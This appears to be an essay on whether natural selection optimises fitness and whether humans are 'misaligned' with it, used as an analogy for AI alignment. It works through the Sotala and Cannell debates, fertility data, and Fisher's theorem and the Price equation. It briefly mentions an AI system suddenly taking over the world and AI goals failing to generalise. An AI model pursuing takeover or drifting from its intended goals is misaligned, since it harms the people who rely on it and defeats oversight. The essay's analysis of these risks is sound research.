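Philosophers who call fitness a propensity treat it like the fragility of a glass, which is disposed to break because of its structure even if nobody ever drops it. On this view, an identical twin who dies by accident is as fit as the one who survives. The fitter type can fail to spread, and in small populations it sometimes does because of drift. "The fitter type tends to spread" is therefore not an empty statement about whoever happened to survive.

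An organism's propensity to reproduce exists before the outcome, so it is a better candidate for a criterion than a count of births. But the propensity still depends on the organism's traits and surroundings, so defining fitness this way answers the tautology charge without supplying a target separate from those traits and surroundings.

### More than one way to count

Biologists could instead try to define fitness directly, as how well an organism suits its environment. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares this "ecological" fitness to a square peg in a square hole, and warns that the idea is fraught with difficulties. A moth, for example, has to hide, keep warm and find a mate, and there is no obvious way to combine these into one measure except by their effect on reproduction.

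Reproduction has no single measure either. Besides actual offspring, expected offspring and inclusive fitness, Kimbrough describes J. M. Thoday's 1953 definition of fitness as the probability that descendants will still exist after a suitably long time. Fruit flies that carry the "grandchildless" gene do well if one counts offspring but very badly by Thoday's measure, because their offspring are sterile. Kimbrough takes a milder case from the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, in which a gene that greatly speeds up the growth of a plant's pollen tubes will spread even if it moderately harms the adult plant.

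The philosopher André Ariew and the geneticist Richard Lewontin argue that no single concept of fitness serves every case. One difficulty is that the timing of reproduction can matter as well as the number of offspring. Suppose one type has 2 offspring at the age of one and then dies, while another has 3 at the age of two and then dies. After two years the early breeders have multiplied by 4 and the late breeders by 3, so the early breeders gain share. In a shrinking population the late breeders can have the advantage. If early breeders leave 0.5 offspring each and late breeders 0.4, then after two years the early type has shrunk to 0.25 of its original numbers and the late type only to 0.4. In both cases, the type with more offspring per parent loses share.

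When measures of fitness disagree, the word "exact" in Yudkowsky's point 16 is difficult to defend, which weakens the argument from evolution. But the measures agree in many ordinary cases. Someone who has no children and does nothing for relatives scores badly on all of them, so the weaker claim that people often act against fitness still holds.

### Cause or summary

A more radical position in the philosophy of biology treats both fitness and selection itself as statistical. *Four Pillars of Statisticalism* (Walsh, Ariew and Matthen, 2017) defends a statistical interpretation of population genetics. On this interpretation, the models explain, predict and quantify changes in populations without identifying their causes. On the causal interpretation, the models describe what causes those changes.

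Matthen and Ariew, and separately Walsh, Tim Lewens and Ariew, published versions of the view in 2002. Matthen and Ariew distinguished everyday "vernacular" fitness from "predictive" fitness, a statistical measure of how fast a gene, trait or organism should increase its representation relative to others. On this view, the causes are events such as a bird eating a moth or a frost killing one. Selection is the sum of thousands of such events and is not itself a cause, just as a city's death rate does not cause its deaths.

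Shapiro and Sober objected in 2007 that these philosophers were trying to show by pure reasoning that selection is an epiphenomenon, an effect with no effects of its own. *Autonomous Statistical Explanations and Epiphenomenalism*, a reply to them, denies that the statistical account of explanation needs that claim.

A more direct causal reply compares two populations of moths, one all dark and one mixed, living in separate clean woods with the same birds. The mixed population will turn light and the all-dark one won't (unless a mutation turns up), even though each dark moth faces the same danger in both woods. The difference comes from variation, which only a population can have, so it looks like a cause at the level of the population. The statistical side can answer that the variation matters only through what happens to individual moths. Deulofeu (2023) accordingly describes the dispute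 as a rather metaphysical one about the level at which causal relations exist, where both populations and individuals could be candidates but the statistical side allows only individuals.

If selection is only a summary, it can't optimise anything, and step 1 would need restating in terms of births and deaths. If selection is a cause, step 1 could be true, but the causal view doesn't establish it. A cause can change the mixture of moths in a wood without pushing towards any fixed end, and the causal view doesn't identify inclusive fitness as such an end. The argument from evolution can therefore stay neutral between the two views as long as it needs only a selection criterion.

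### Copies of what?

The phrase "leaves more copies" doesn't specify what is copied. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* favors inherited traits over DNA molecules, based on two meanings of the word "gene". A molecular gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell transcribes into a working RNA molecule. A Mendelian gene is a unit of heredity, whatever it consists of, and the essay holds that selection works on Mendelian genes. Human red blood cells lose their nuclei, and the DNA in them, but this doesn't reduce fitness because these cells don't give rise to the next generation.

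In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares asks whether parents would protest if their children moved from biology to silicon. Like the imagined treatment for children, this example is weaker if fitness is defined by heritable traits rather than DNA, because the children could keep those traits in silicon. His stronger example is to ask whether you would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used your atoms to maximise the inclusive fitness of your genes. Hardly anyone would, even if the replacement spread their heritable traits instead of their DNA. So people don't value fitness above everything else under either definition.

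The essay acknowledges in a footnote that the line between traits and molecules isn't entirely sharp. Transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can move or copy themselves within a genome, fall somewhere between units of inheritance and plain molecular replicators. Gene drives, a related case raised in the discussion of Sotala's post, are genetic constructs built with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. More than the usual half of a carrier's offspring inherit them, so they can spread through a population even if they seriously harm the animals that carry them. The variant that spreads is good at getting itself inherited, whether or not it produces a trait that helps the organism.

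### What selection favoured in humans

Sotala thinks selection favoured particular desires, so he judges humans by whether they have those desires and not by their fitness. He lists desires to have sex, to have children and to look after children, each for its own sake, and thinks people still have all three. Some people care more about other things, but selection gave them those desires too.

Sotala also denies that contraception broke a link between sex and reproduction that had held until then, because people limited the number of their children long before it. He quotes *The Anthropology of Childhood*, which reports that the Ache, a foraging people in Paraguay, disposed of roughly a fifth of their children, and that 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in infanticide during one period of fieldwork. A newborn dies if nobody cares for it, so a desire for sex was never enough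 to produce surviving offspring. The book also reports that foragers, for whom children are a burden, have far fewer of them than farmers, for whom children are useful workers. Sotala infers that humans evolved a way of weighing children against other things that still works as it always did. He borrows the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that growing wealth is returning people to forager-like habits.

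leogao agrees that humans still have the drives that selection gave them, and replies that the argument from evolution never denied it. The same drives used to lead reliably to descendants and now do so much less well. Taboos against infanticide also pushed the other way in the past. Another commenter points out that forager societies did not have the below-replacement fertility that is now common in rich countries. If so, the forager comparison explains why people want fewer children when children are costly, but not why the number has fallen so low.

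By this stage the two sides mostly agree about what people want and disagree about what to compare it with. People look fairly successful if the standard is "caring about offspring", but a childless couple with plenty of money looks like a failure if the standard is the number of descendants. Sotala's version has a problem, though. If selection favoured a whole system for weighing desires according to circumstances, then nearly anything that system leads people to do counts as what selection favoured, including having no children, and it becomes hard to describe any behaviour that would count as a miss. A supporter of Sotala's post thinks it shows that inclusive genetic fitness is "not a unified loss function", because its content depends entirely on the environment. That may be right, but a collection of evolved desires is even less like a loss function, because the only way it can score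 one outcome against another is by consulting the people whose alignment is in question.

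## The case that humans have done well by selection's standard

Sotala's critics judge people by how many descendants they leave, and by that standard a childless couple has failed. One can accept the standard and still deny that humans as a whole have failed, since there are more than eight billion of them. Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) makes this case at length. The "sharp left turn" is Soares's term for when an AI's abilities carry over to new situations but its alignment doesn't. Cannell thinks humans stayed aligned with selection's standard when their abilities grew rapidly.

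Cannell treats natural selection as the optimizer, and its standard is the number of copies of the genes that define humans. He gives a typical great ape species a score of 1 and humans a score above 10,000. The United Nations (2024) put the world's population at 8.2 billion in 2024, so the claim holds if a typical great ape species has fewer than about 820,000 members, as chimpanzees and gorillas probably do. Cannell dismisses arguments over the exact definition of the standard because he thinks humans succeed by any reasonable one.

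A large population doesn't by itself show what people want. Cannell connects the two in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue with the LessWrong user TekhneMakre. Nobody can write down what a human brain optimises for and compare it directly with fitness, so he compares results. Human brains have been pushing the world towards their goals for about 10,000 years, and the world they produced scores very high on fitness. He concludes that any misalignment between the brain's goals and fitness had a small net impact.

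This argument is compatible with some people having no children, because in many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce, and selection depends on some of them failing to reproduce. Cannell holds that a population can be perfectly aligned even when nearly all its members are almost completely misaligned. He concedes that this protection would disappear if one AI system suddenly took over the world, which he compares to a single medieval person doing so by magic. He puts the chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on fitness at between 50% and 90%.

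Cannell also describes failure, in which a species would become too intelligent to reproduce and then die out. If that were common, there should be ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or elephants, and nobody has found any. But a commenter on the essay points out that intelligence may be rare. Only one species is known to have built a civilisation, so the lack of failed civilisations is weak evidence that civilisations seldom fail.

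### A test that cattle also pass

Inferring well-fitting goals from a good result leads to an odd conclusion about cattle. Another commenter on Cannell's essay proposes measuring a species' success by its total body mass and notes that only cattle beat humans (the ranking covers land mammals). Human brains reshaped the world into one with an enormous number of copies of cattle genes. By Cannell's reasoning, any misalignment between human brains and the fitness of cattle must be small. Yet few people care how many cattle there are. They want beef and milk, and the herds would shrink if factories could make both more cheaply.

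TekhneMakre makes a similar point about human numbers in the dialogue. People build technology for many reasons, technology gives them power, and for a time there are more copies of their DNA, but the copies may be a by-product. To learn what people want, we have to look at what they do when they are no longer short of resources. Cannell objects that "for a time" assumes a decline, which is the point in dispute, and that only past events count as evidence. TekhneMakre replies that what people say and feel they intend is already evidence about their intentions. That seems right, although some people's intentions are a poor guide to what a whole population will do.

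The two sides also set different thresholds for success. Cannell counts a species as successful if it is far from extinction. He says the richest people own perhaps $100 billion of the world's $100 trillion, and nobody calls them failures at being rich. One of his commenters guesses that the future will reach about 1% of what would be possible by selection's standard, and calls that a failure. Neither threshold is much use for telling species apart, because probably every organism falls short of the maximum, and most living species are not close to extinction, including many whose brains never faced contraception or anything like it.

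### The winner depends on the weighting

Cannell's score of 10,000 comes from comparing the number of humans with the number of other great apes. Counting individuals across all of life puts bacteria far ahead, and comparing total body mass among land mammals puts cattle first. Humans may hold the record for speed of growth, as Cannell suggests. Another measure is the number of descendant species, since a commenter mentions the ancestor of all mammals as an earlier case of great success. *Homo sapiens* has no descendant species so far. If every surviving species has the same weight, eight billion humans count the same as a rhino species with a few hundred members.

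Selection doesn't determine which weighting is right. Alleles within a single population compete for shares of the same gene pool, so there is a natural way to compare them, but humans, bacteria and cattle have no common pool. Cannell is right that the details of the weighting hardly matter when humans are compared with chimpanzees, but they determine the result when humans are compared with all species.

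### Number against share

TekhneMakre's main objection is that the number of copies was never the standard. Selection promotes alleles that increase their *share* of the gene pool. TekhneMakre imagines two alleles in a species whose environment supports only a fixed number of animals:

- Allele A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than the others, but each copy of it makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less.
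- Allele B makes its carriers reproduce slightly less than the others, but each copy makes every member reproduce slightly more.

Selection can replace allele B with allele A even when B would have left more copies in total, and even if the species then dies out. So selection can lower a population's fitness, and a large population is no sign that selection was aiming at one.

One commenter on Cannell's essay thinks the share standard can't be right. An allele that cut the species from a million animals to ten, but was present in all ten, would have a perfect score. If it killed all of them, its score would be unclear. People who prefer the share standard accept the first result, because they don't think selection has any way to avoid extinction. Cannell's better reply is that selection also acts on larger units. Local groups full of harmful alleles lose out to other groups, and organisms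 carry defences against transposable elements. TekhneMakre agrees that selection between groups and species happens, but thinks it is far weaker than selection within the gene pool.

Growth in human numbers can't count as success or failure by the share standard, though neither side dwells on this. The shares of all the alleles of a gene add up to 100% whether there are ten thousand people or eight billion. The standard can be used to rank alleles, and individuals by what they do for their alleles, but not to score humanity as a whole.

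TekhneMakre handles this by separating two processes that are both called evolution. "General Evolution" covers every pattern that becomes more common by making copies, including species and catchy ideas. "Lineage Evolution" is the line of descent from the first life form to one living species. Cannell's headcount applies to General Evolution, but nearly all the selection that built human brains happened in the human lineage, among individuals who differed in how well they spread their genes.

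Cannell answers in the dialogue by comparing a species to a large company, where most innovation comes from internal competition and the company still mostly pursues profit. But companies have managers who can stop an internal rivalry that loses money. The closest equivalent for a species is extinction, which comes late and may remove the harmful allele only along with every member of the species.

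### Passing up chances to reproduce

TekhneMakre thinks individual humans plainly don't try to spread their genes as much as they can. Few men are very interested in donating sperm, and many people who could raise children have sex while taking care never to conceive. TekhneMakre is revolted by the idea of a humanity made up only of copies of TekhneMakre, and hopes for a future that no longer revolves around copying DNA.

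Cannell says the reason someone fails to reproduce makes no difference, because choosing to have no children and dying young are failures of different parts of the organism with the same result. That is true of the effect on allele frequencies. But the argument from evolution is about what people are trying to do, and there the reason matters a great deal, because someone who dies at fifteen might have wanted ten children.

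Cannell has a stronger point about the exceptions, people who pursue reproduction directly. Some men go to great trouble to donate sperm for little or no pay, and a few have committed serious crimes to do it. The old nobility cared intensely about bloodlines. Cannell says that a Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin was explicitly pursuing fitness, as far as anyone could before biologists had defined it. And if the brain's other mechanisms began to fail too often, genes that make people care about reproduction directly would become more common. TekhneMakre counts the prolific donors, and women who freely choose to have a dozen children, as people who really are optimising for fitness, but says there are very few of them.

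Both can be right about this. One commenter observes that the mismatch could be much larger, with nobody caring about their own children, or much smaller, with men paying their life savings for the chance to donate sperm. By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre no longer thinks that evolution has a utility function and speaks of selection-misalignment instead.

### Existence as the standard

A broader version of the optimistic case applies selection to more than genes. On this view, natural selection favours whatever comes into being, more so if it lasts, and most of all if it makes copies of itself. Genes do this well, but so do ideas that stick in the mind, tools that are easy to copy, and rocks at the bottom of a mountain. People can then meet selection's standard by continuing to exist, without having families of fifty children. Humanity also has some chance of spreading across the stars,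 which very few things could ever do. It is surprising that urges that worked in 200,000 BC should lead there, and on this view that suggests humans are oddly well aligned, though they may still destroy themselves first.

The argument for measuring success by share of the population rather than by number applies here too. Selection can favour a type that is driving its own group extinct, as long as its share of the remaining group rises. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a population, has no term that favours greater total numbers.

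Even if existence were the standard, we could infer little about humans' goals from their meeting it, because surviving and gathering resources help with almost any long-term aim. A civilisation devoted to music or to war would want to last. If humans reach the stars, that would be evidence that they are capable, but only weak evidence that selection gave them the goal of lasting. The standard is also very hard to fail, because anything that still exists has met it so far.

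Past selection also doesn't determine how to extend its standard to such a future. If people replaced DNA with some other material, the future would score zero on a standard that counts DNA molecules but might score very high on one that counts inherited traits. A commenter on Cannell's essay notes that both standards fit the whole history of life equally well.

### Do small families leave more descendants?

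TekhneMakre's examples show people having fewer children than they could, but these people may not have fewer descendants, since children from small families might be healthier or richer and have more children themselves. If so, a couple with two children could be doing well by the individual standard.

Large families did have disadvantages in the past. Records of 21,684 couples who married in Utah between 1860 and 1895 show that parents with more children tended to die sooner, especially mothers, and that a parent's death reduced the children's own chances of surviving and reproducing. *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, which follows three generations of Finns through church registers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, also reports evidence of a trade-off between the number of children and how well they did. Having the most births therefore need not lead to the most descendants,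 so a family of fifty is the wrong standard for judging reproductive success.

There is less evidence for foragers. According to *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, !Kung mothers in the Kalahari carry their children for longer where there are more predators, which delays the next conception. That looks like a sensible balance between the number of children and their safety, but it doesn't show that this spacing left the most descendants. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, cite some evidence that family sizes in traditional societies are close to the local optimum, along with work that disputes it.

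The answer is much clearer in rich societies. In 1995 the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and others published a study of men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. The grant record on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a plan to interview a representative sample of 750 Anglo and Hispanic men over 50, an age by which most men have finished having children. *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) cites the 1995 study as evidence that modern fertility does not maximise fitness.

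Their explanation is that wealth among foragers is mostly food, and a well-fed mother conceives again sooner, so more income leads to more children. That link broke once wealth took the form of land and money. People still respond to the old cues that skill and investment in children help them succeed, and modern economies pay educated workers so much more that parents put more into each child and have fewer of them. Many also postpone having children until it is too late to have as many as they wanted. This complicates TekhneMakre's case a little, because it means low fertility is partly unintended, but the number of children people want is often only about two.

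Goodman and colleagues tested whether having a small family increases a person's fitness in later generations. They took 13,672 people born at the Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to find all their descendants up to the end of 2009. To estimate fitness, they multiplied the number of further children each living descendant could expect to have by that descendant's relatedness to the original person. For example, two grandchildren who could each expect to have 1.6 more children would add 2 × 1.6 × 0.25 = 0.8 to a person's fitness.

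Children from small families did better in life. Those from families of one or two children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher, and incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher, than those from families of seven or more. The gains were largest in well-off families, and many lasted into later generations. But the descendants of small or well-off families didn't have more children. The number of children a person had strongly predicted their long-term fitness, so having fewer children generally meant having fewer descendants.

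The Swedes did not gain more descendants later by having fewer children, so this result counts against the claim that individuals do well by selection's standard. The result is limited because people who have large families may differ from others in ways that the registers don't record, and because the fitness measure counts only direct descendants, leaving out help to nieces or cousins. Still, defending modern families as good fitness strategies would require evidence from another population.

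The people in the Swedish study had 1.7 children on average, and those children had 1.8. Since each child has two parents, the population's mean fitness was about 0.85 in the first generation and 0.9 in the second, both below replacement. This doesn't mean that selection disfavoured these people, because relative fitness compares them with one another.

### Births worldwide

Cannell's case rests on the size of the whole human population, which is still growing, but more slowly. According to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), women now have 2.25 children on average, down from 3.31 in 1990. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

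The world's population may peak earlier. In *Terra Incognita* (August 2026), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect it to peak at around nine billion in about 2056. They calculate that the world's fertility rate this year is at most 2.19, as Qazinform reported in *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* (2026). They put the rate needed to keep the population stable at about 2.20, because more children in poorer countries die before they can have children of their own. They acknowledge that the gap is well within the margin of error. The downward trend is clearer, and very low fertility is no longer confined to rich countries. In 2025 the rate was 0.87 in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.51 in Mexico.

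Humans would still be a success by Cannell's standard, since nine billion people would be more than ten thousand times the number of chimpanzees. But when he wrote, one of his defenders could point out that world fertility was comfortably above replacement, which is no longer true.

The same defender also replied that selection corrects low fertility by itself, because lineages with more children come to make up most of the population. Suppose 1% of people belong to a type whose women have 2.5 children, the rest have 1.5, and children always belong to their parents' type. The ratio between the two groups grows by a factor of 5/3 each generation, and (5/3)<sup>9</sup> is about 99, so the type makes up half the population after nine generations, or roughly 250 years. Since children often don't follow their parents, the real change would probably take longer. It might also never happen, if people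 change their own genes or leave biology behind before then, as several of Cannell's critics expect.

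## Whether natural selection maximises mean fitness

Population size turned out to be a poor guide to what selection favours, but mean fitness rose every generation in the example of types A and B, and it also rose under the moth breeder. If selection always raised mean fitness, there would be a fairly good case for calling it selection's objective, at least in the loose sense that the bottom of a valley is the target of a ball rolling down it.

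Biologists disagree about whether natural selection maximises mean fitness. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Birch (2016) quotes ecology textbooks that assume it maximises fitness. He contrasts them with the population geneticist A. W. F. Edwards, who calls hill-climbing metaphors "too crude" for the complexities of inheritance. The textbooks are right about one special case, which the hill-climbing picture fits well.

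### Climbing a landscape

Take one gene with a light and a dark allele. Let p be the frequency of the light allele and q = 1 − p the frequency of the dark one. If moths mate at random, a share p² of the young are light-light, 2pq are mixed and q² are dark-dark. Suppose these genotypes have fitnesses w<sub>LL</sub>, w<sub>LD</sub> and w<sub>DD</sub> that never change. Mean fitness is then

w̄ = p²w<sub>LL</sub> + 2pq w<sub>LD</sub> + q²w<sub>DD</sub>.

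A light copy has another light copy as its partner with probability p and a dark one with probability q. So light copies have an average fitness of w<sub>L</sub> = p w<sub>LL</sub> + q w<sub>LD</sub>, and dark copies have w<sub>D</sub> = p w<sub>LD</sub> + q w<sub>DD</sub>. The light allele's frequency in the next generation is p w<sub>L</sub> / w̄. Since w̄ = p w<sub>L</sub> + q w<sub>D</sub>, the change in frequency is

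Δp = pq (w<sub>L</sub> − w<sub>D</sub>) / w̄.

Now differentiate w̄ with respect to p, remembering that q falls as p rises. The result is dw̄/dp = 2(w<sub>L</sub> − w<sub>D</sub>), which turns the last formula into

Δp = (pq / 2w̄) × (dw̄/dp).

This is the geneticist Sewall Wright's result. Everything in front of dw̄/dp is positive, so the light allele spreads exactly when this would raise mean fitness. Wright pictured mean fitness as the height of a landscape, with allele frequencies as the position on the ground, and selection as moving a population uphill. The factor pq makes the movement slow when either allele is rare.

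The breeder's moths fit the formula. The shares he breeds from give the three genotypes fitnesses of 1, 0.75 and 0.5, so mean fitness is 0.5 + 0.5p, with a slope of 0.5 at every p. At p = 0.60, Δp = (0.24 / 1.60) × 0.5 = 0.075, which raises the light allele's frequency to 0.675, as before.

A formula for the direction of movement doesn't rule out a jump over the peak and down the other side, but some algebra does. Because w̄ is quadratic in p, its change over one generation is exactly

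Δw̄ = (Δp)² × [2w̄/(pq) + w<sub>LL</sub> − 2w<sub>LD</sub> + w<sub>DD</sub>].

Mean fitness is at least 2pq w<sub>LD</sub>, so the first term in the brackets is at least 4w<sub>LD</sub>, while the other terms add up to at least −2w<sub>LD</sub>. The bracket therefore can't be negative, and mean fitness can't fall.

Even here, selection reaches the nearest peak, which is not necessarily the highest. Suppose light-light moths have a fitness of 1, dark-dark moths 0.9 and mixed moths 0.8. Mean fitness is lowest when a third of the alleles are light. A population that starts with fewer light alleles than that will lose them all and end with a mean fitness of 0.9, although 1 was possible, because any small increase in light alleles would lower its mean fitness.

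### Fisher's theorem on the breeder's moths

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. According to the theorem, the rate of increase in a population's fitness equals its "genetic variance in fitness". Fisher compared it to the second law of thermodynamics and said it held "the supreme position among the biological sciences".

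The relevant variance is the part that single alleles can account for. We can find it by plotting each genotype's fitness against its share of light alleles (0, ½ or 1) and fitting a straight line, giving more weight to common genotypes. Half the slope of this line is the expected change in fitness from replacing one dark allele with a light one, which Fisher called an average effect. The additive genetic variance is the variance of the fitnesses on the line.

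For the moths, the three fitnesses already lie on a line, so all of the variance is additive:

0.36 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.48 × (0.75 − 0.8)² + 0.16 × (0.5 − 0.8)² = 0.03.

In a model with separate generations, the theorem gives the increase in mean fitness as this variance divided by mean fitness, which is 0.03 / 0.80 = 0.0375. After one round of breeding, the light allele's frequency is 0.675, so mean fitness has risen from 0.80 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.675 = 0.8375, an increase of exactly 0.0375.

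Fisher's fundamental theorem seems to prove that selection never lowers mean fitness, because a variance can't be negative. Wright read it as support for his adaptive landscape. Fisher vigorously opposed that reading, and in 1941 he constructed an example in which an evolving population's mean fitness falls.

### What Price found in the theorem

For about forty years, most geneticists thought the theorem held only in special cases, but George Price showed that it holds more generally. Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, counts the modern interpretation of the theorem among Price's three lasting contributions.

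Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, wrote that one of Fisher's definitions contains "the most confusing published scientific writing I know of". He also suspected that the publisher of the 1958 edition had printed an old version of one passage and its replacement one after the other. He nevertheless upheld Fisher's central result, and *What was Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* also defends the theorem as true if its terms are used strictly as Fisher defined them.

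Price's explanation is that Fisher was describing only part of the change in mean fitness. With one gene, the fitted line passes through the population's average, so w̄ = a + sp, where s is the slope and a is the line's height when p is 0. In the next generation the allele frequency is p′, and a new line, with a′ and s′, may fit best. The total change is then

Δw̄ = s(p′ − p) + [(a′ − a) + (s′ − s)p′].

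Fisher's theorem is about s(p′ − p), the change that would have happened if the line had stayed where it was. He attributed the terms in brackets to changes in the environment, in a broad sense that included the climate, crowding and other species, and also two genetic effects, dominance and epistasis. Dominance means that the mixed genotype's fitness isn't midway between the other two, and epistasis means that one gene's effect depends on which alleles an organism has of other genes.

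*The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Grafen 2018) adapts a numerical example from the geneticists Warren Ewens and Sabin Lessard that shows how much the bracketed terms can matter. Three genotypes have fitnesses of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 and start at 20%, 40% and 40% of the population. The fitter allele rises from 40% to 44%, however the organisms mate. The best line has a slope of about 0.286, so Fisher's part of the change in mean fitness is 0.286 × 0.04, or about 0.0114.

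| Mating system | Fisher's part | Rest of the change | Total change in mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mating | +0.0114 | −0.0041 | +0.0074 |
| Self-fertilisation | +0.0114 | +0.0106 | +0.0220 |

The total is three times as large under self-fertilisation, because selfing produces more of the two pure genotypes, which here do better on average than the mixed one. Birch reports that Ewens interprets Fisher's part as what one can work out without knowing who mates with whom.

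Price also explained why Fisher cared so little about the total change in mean fitness. Fisher measured fitness as a growth rate, which is zero in a population of constant size. A species would eventually overrun the earth if its mean fitness stayed well above zero, and die out if it stayed well below. So over long periods the total change must stay near zero, regardless of selection. Grafen makes the same point by adding crowding to his example. If crowding keeps the population at a constant size, mean fitness stays at exactly 1, while allele frequencies change just as before.

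Price was still disappointed with the theorem. On his reading, selection always improves a species' fitness for the conditions of an instant earlier, but those conditions keep changing. He thought mean fitness was therefore about as likely to fall under selection as to rise, and he wished for a theorem about fitness measured by a fixed standard. Someone who calls mean fitness an objective would need roughly the same kind of theorem.

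### The Price equation

Price had already found a more general way to separate selection from everything else. Let w be an individual's number of offspring, crediting half of each one to each parent, and let z be any trait one can measure. Let Δz be the difference between an individual's z and the average z of its offspring. To get the average trait in the next generation, weight each parent's offspring by their number:

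z̄′ = E[w(z + Δz)] / w̄,

where E stands for the average over all individuals in the parents' generation. Multiply both sides by w̄ and subtract w̄z̄:

w̄(z̄′ − z̄) = E(wz) − w̄z̄ + E(wΔz).

The first two terms on the right are the definition of the covariance of w and z, so

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

This is the Price equation. The covariance measures selection on the trait, and it is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The last term measures how much offspring differ from their parents, counting parents with many offspring more heavily. Mutation can contribute to it, and so can alleles that get into more than the usual half of the sex cells.

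To apply the equation to an allele, let z be the share of an individual's own copies that are light, again 0, ½ or 1. If transmission is fair, the expected share in an offspring is midway between its parents' shares. Whatever it gains compared with one parent it loses compared with the other, so the last term averages out to zero and

Δp = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

For the moths, E(wz) is 0.36 × 1 + 0.48 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.54, and w̄p is 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. The covariance is the difference between them, 0.06, and dividing it by the mean fitness of 0.80 again gives 0.075.

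Fisher's theorem for one gene follows in a line or two. The slope of the best-fitting line is s = Cov(w, z) / Var(z), so

sΔp = Cov(w, z)² / (Var(z) × w̄).

The additive variance is s²Var(z), which equals Cov(w, z)² / Var(z). Fisher's part of the change is therefore the additive variance divided by mean fitness.

The trait can also be fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so

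w̄Δw̄ = Var(w) + E(wΔw).

For asexual types that breed true and keep constant fitnesses, such as A and B, the last term is zero and mean fitness must rise whenever the types differ in fitness. Otherwise the last term can be negative and larger in size than the variance, so mean fitness can fall. The Price equation is true by algebra, so it can't rule out either result. Whether mean fitness rises depends on how faithfully offspring inherit their parents' fitness.

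### Two genes, and a mean fitness that falls

Sexual reproduction makes the inheritance of fitness unreliable. In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran published a two-gene model in which mean fitness falls over time and the population settles far from any fitness peak. He concluded that adaptive landscapes of the kind Wright proposed do not exist.

A smaller example shows how mean fitness can fall. Each organism carries one copy of each of two genes, the first with alleles A and a, and the second with alleles B and b. AB and ab organisms always have a fitness of 1, perhaps because their parts fit together, while Ab and aB organisms always have a fitness of 0.5. The population starts as half AB and half ab, so its mean fitness is 1.

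If the organisms mate at random, half of all matings pair AB with ab. With free recombination, half of the offspring of these matings are Ab or aB. A quarter of the next generation therefore has mismatched alleles, and mean fitness is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875.

Selection then removes half of the mismatched offspring, so matched types rise from 75% of the offspring to about 86% of the adults. But when these adults mate, only about 68% of their offspring are matched.

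| Generation | Matched at birth | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.000 |
| 1 | 75.0% | 0.875 |
| 2 | 67.9% | 0.839 |
| 3 | 65.4% | 0.827 |
| Eventually | 64.0% | 0.820 |

A and B each stay at a frequency of 50%. Neither allele at either locus has higher average fitness than its rival, so the additive variance is zero, and so is the part of the change in mean fitness that Fisher's theorem describes. The theorem holds exactly in every generation while mean fitness falls by almost a fifth.

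This population isn't at a stable equilibrium. If AB became slightly more common than ab, A would occur more often with B than with b, so A would be fitter than a, and B fitter than b. AB would take over and mean fitness would return to 1. So the example refutes the claim that mean fitness always rises, but refuting the claim that populations settle only at peaks requires Moran's stronger result.

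The first fall in mean fitness seems to be due to recombination, since everyone in generation 0 had the same fitness and selection had no differences to act on. In later generations, selection raises the average fitness of the survivors, but breeding then lowers it by more. Birch's explanation is that whether an allele spreads depends on how well its current carriers do, not on what combinations their offspring will inherit.

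### When the best genotype can't breed true

Even a single gene can keep a population from consisting entirely of its fittest genotype. The usual example is sickle-cell anaemia, a serious blood disease in people who inherit two copies of the sickle allele. One copy protects against malaria and doesn't cause the disease. As with the sticklebacks, the mixed genotype does best but doesn't breed true.

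Suppose that in a region with malaria, people with two normal copies of the haemoglobin gene have a fitness of 0.9, people with one normal and one sickle copy have 1, and people with two sickle copies have 0.2. (These figures are made up, but the pattern is real.) Mean fitness under random mating peaks at about 0.911, when the sickle allele has a frequency of one in nine. Selection moves the population to this frequency and keeps it there. At this peak, about 79% of people have no protection against malaria, 20% have the best genotype and 1.2% have sickle-cell disease.

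Now suppose everyone starts with one copy of each allele. Mean fitness is 1, the highest possible value. After one round of random mating, a quarter of the children have two normal copies, half have one of each and a quarter have two sickle copies, so mean fitness drops to 0.775. Selection then raises it, but only to 0.911. This doesn't contradict the result for one gene, because the starting population wasn't in the proportions that random mating produces. But selection can't keep a population at the highest mean fitness its alleles allow unless something changes how those alleles are inherited.

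Birch, in *Fitness maximization*, uses the same case to distinguish maximising a population's mean fitness from maximising the fitness of its individual members. Given random mating, the sickle-cell equilibrium is a peak of mean fitness, yet most organisms in it are less fit than they could be.

### Small populations

These calculations all assume a population so large that chance averages out. In a small population, drift can lower mean fitness even where Wright's formula predicts a rise. Suppose the breeder has room for only ten moths in the next generation, which carry 20 copies of the gene. Each copy has a 67.5% chance of being light. There is about a 17% chance that fewer than 12 are light, which would make the light allele's frequency, and so mean fitness, lower than in his original stock. With a thousand moths, the chance that mean fitness falls is less than one in a billion.

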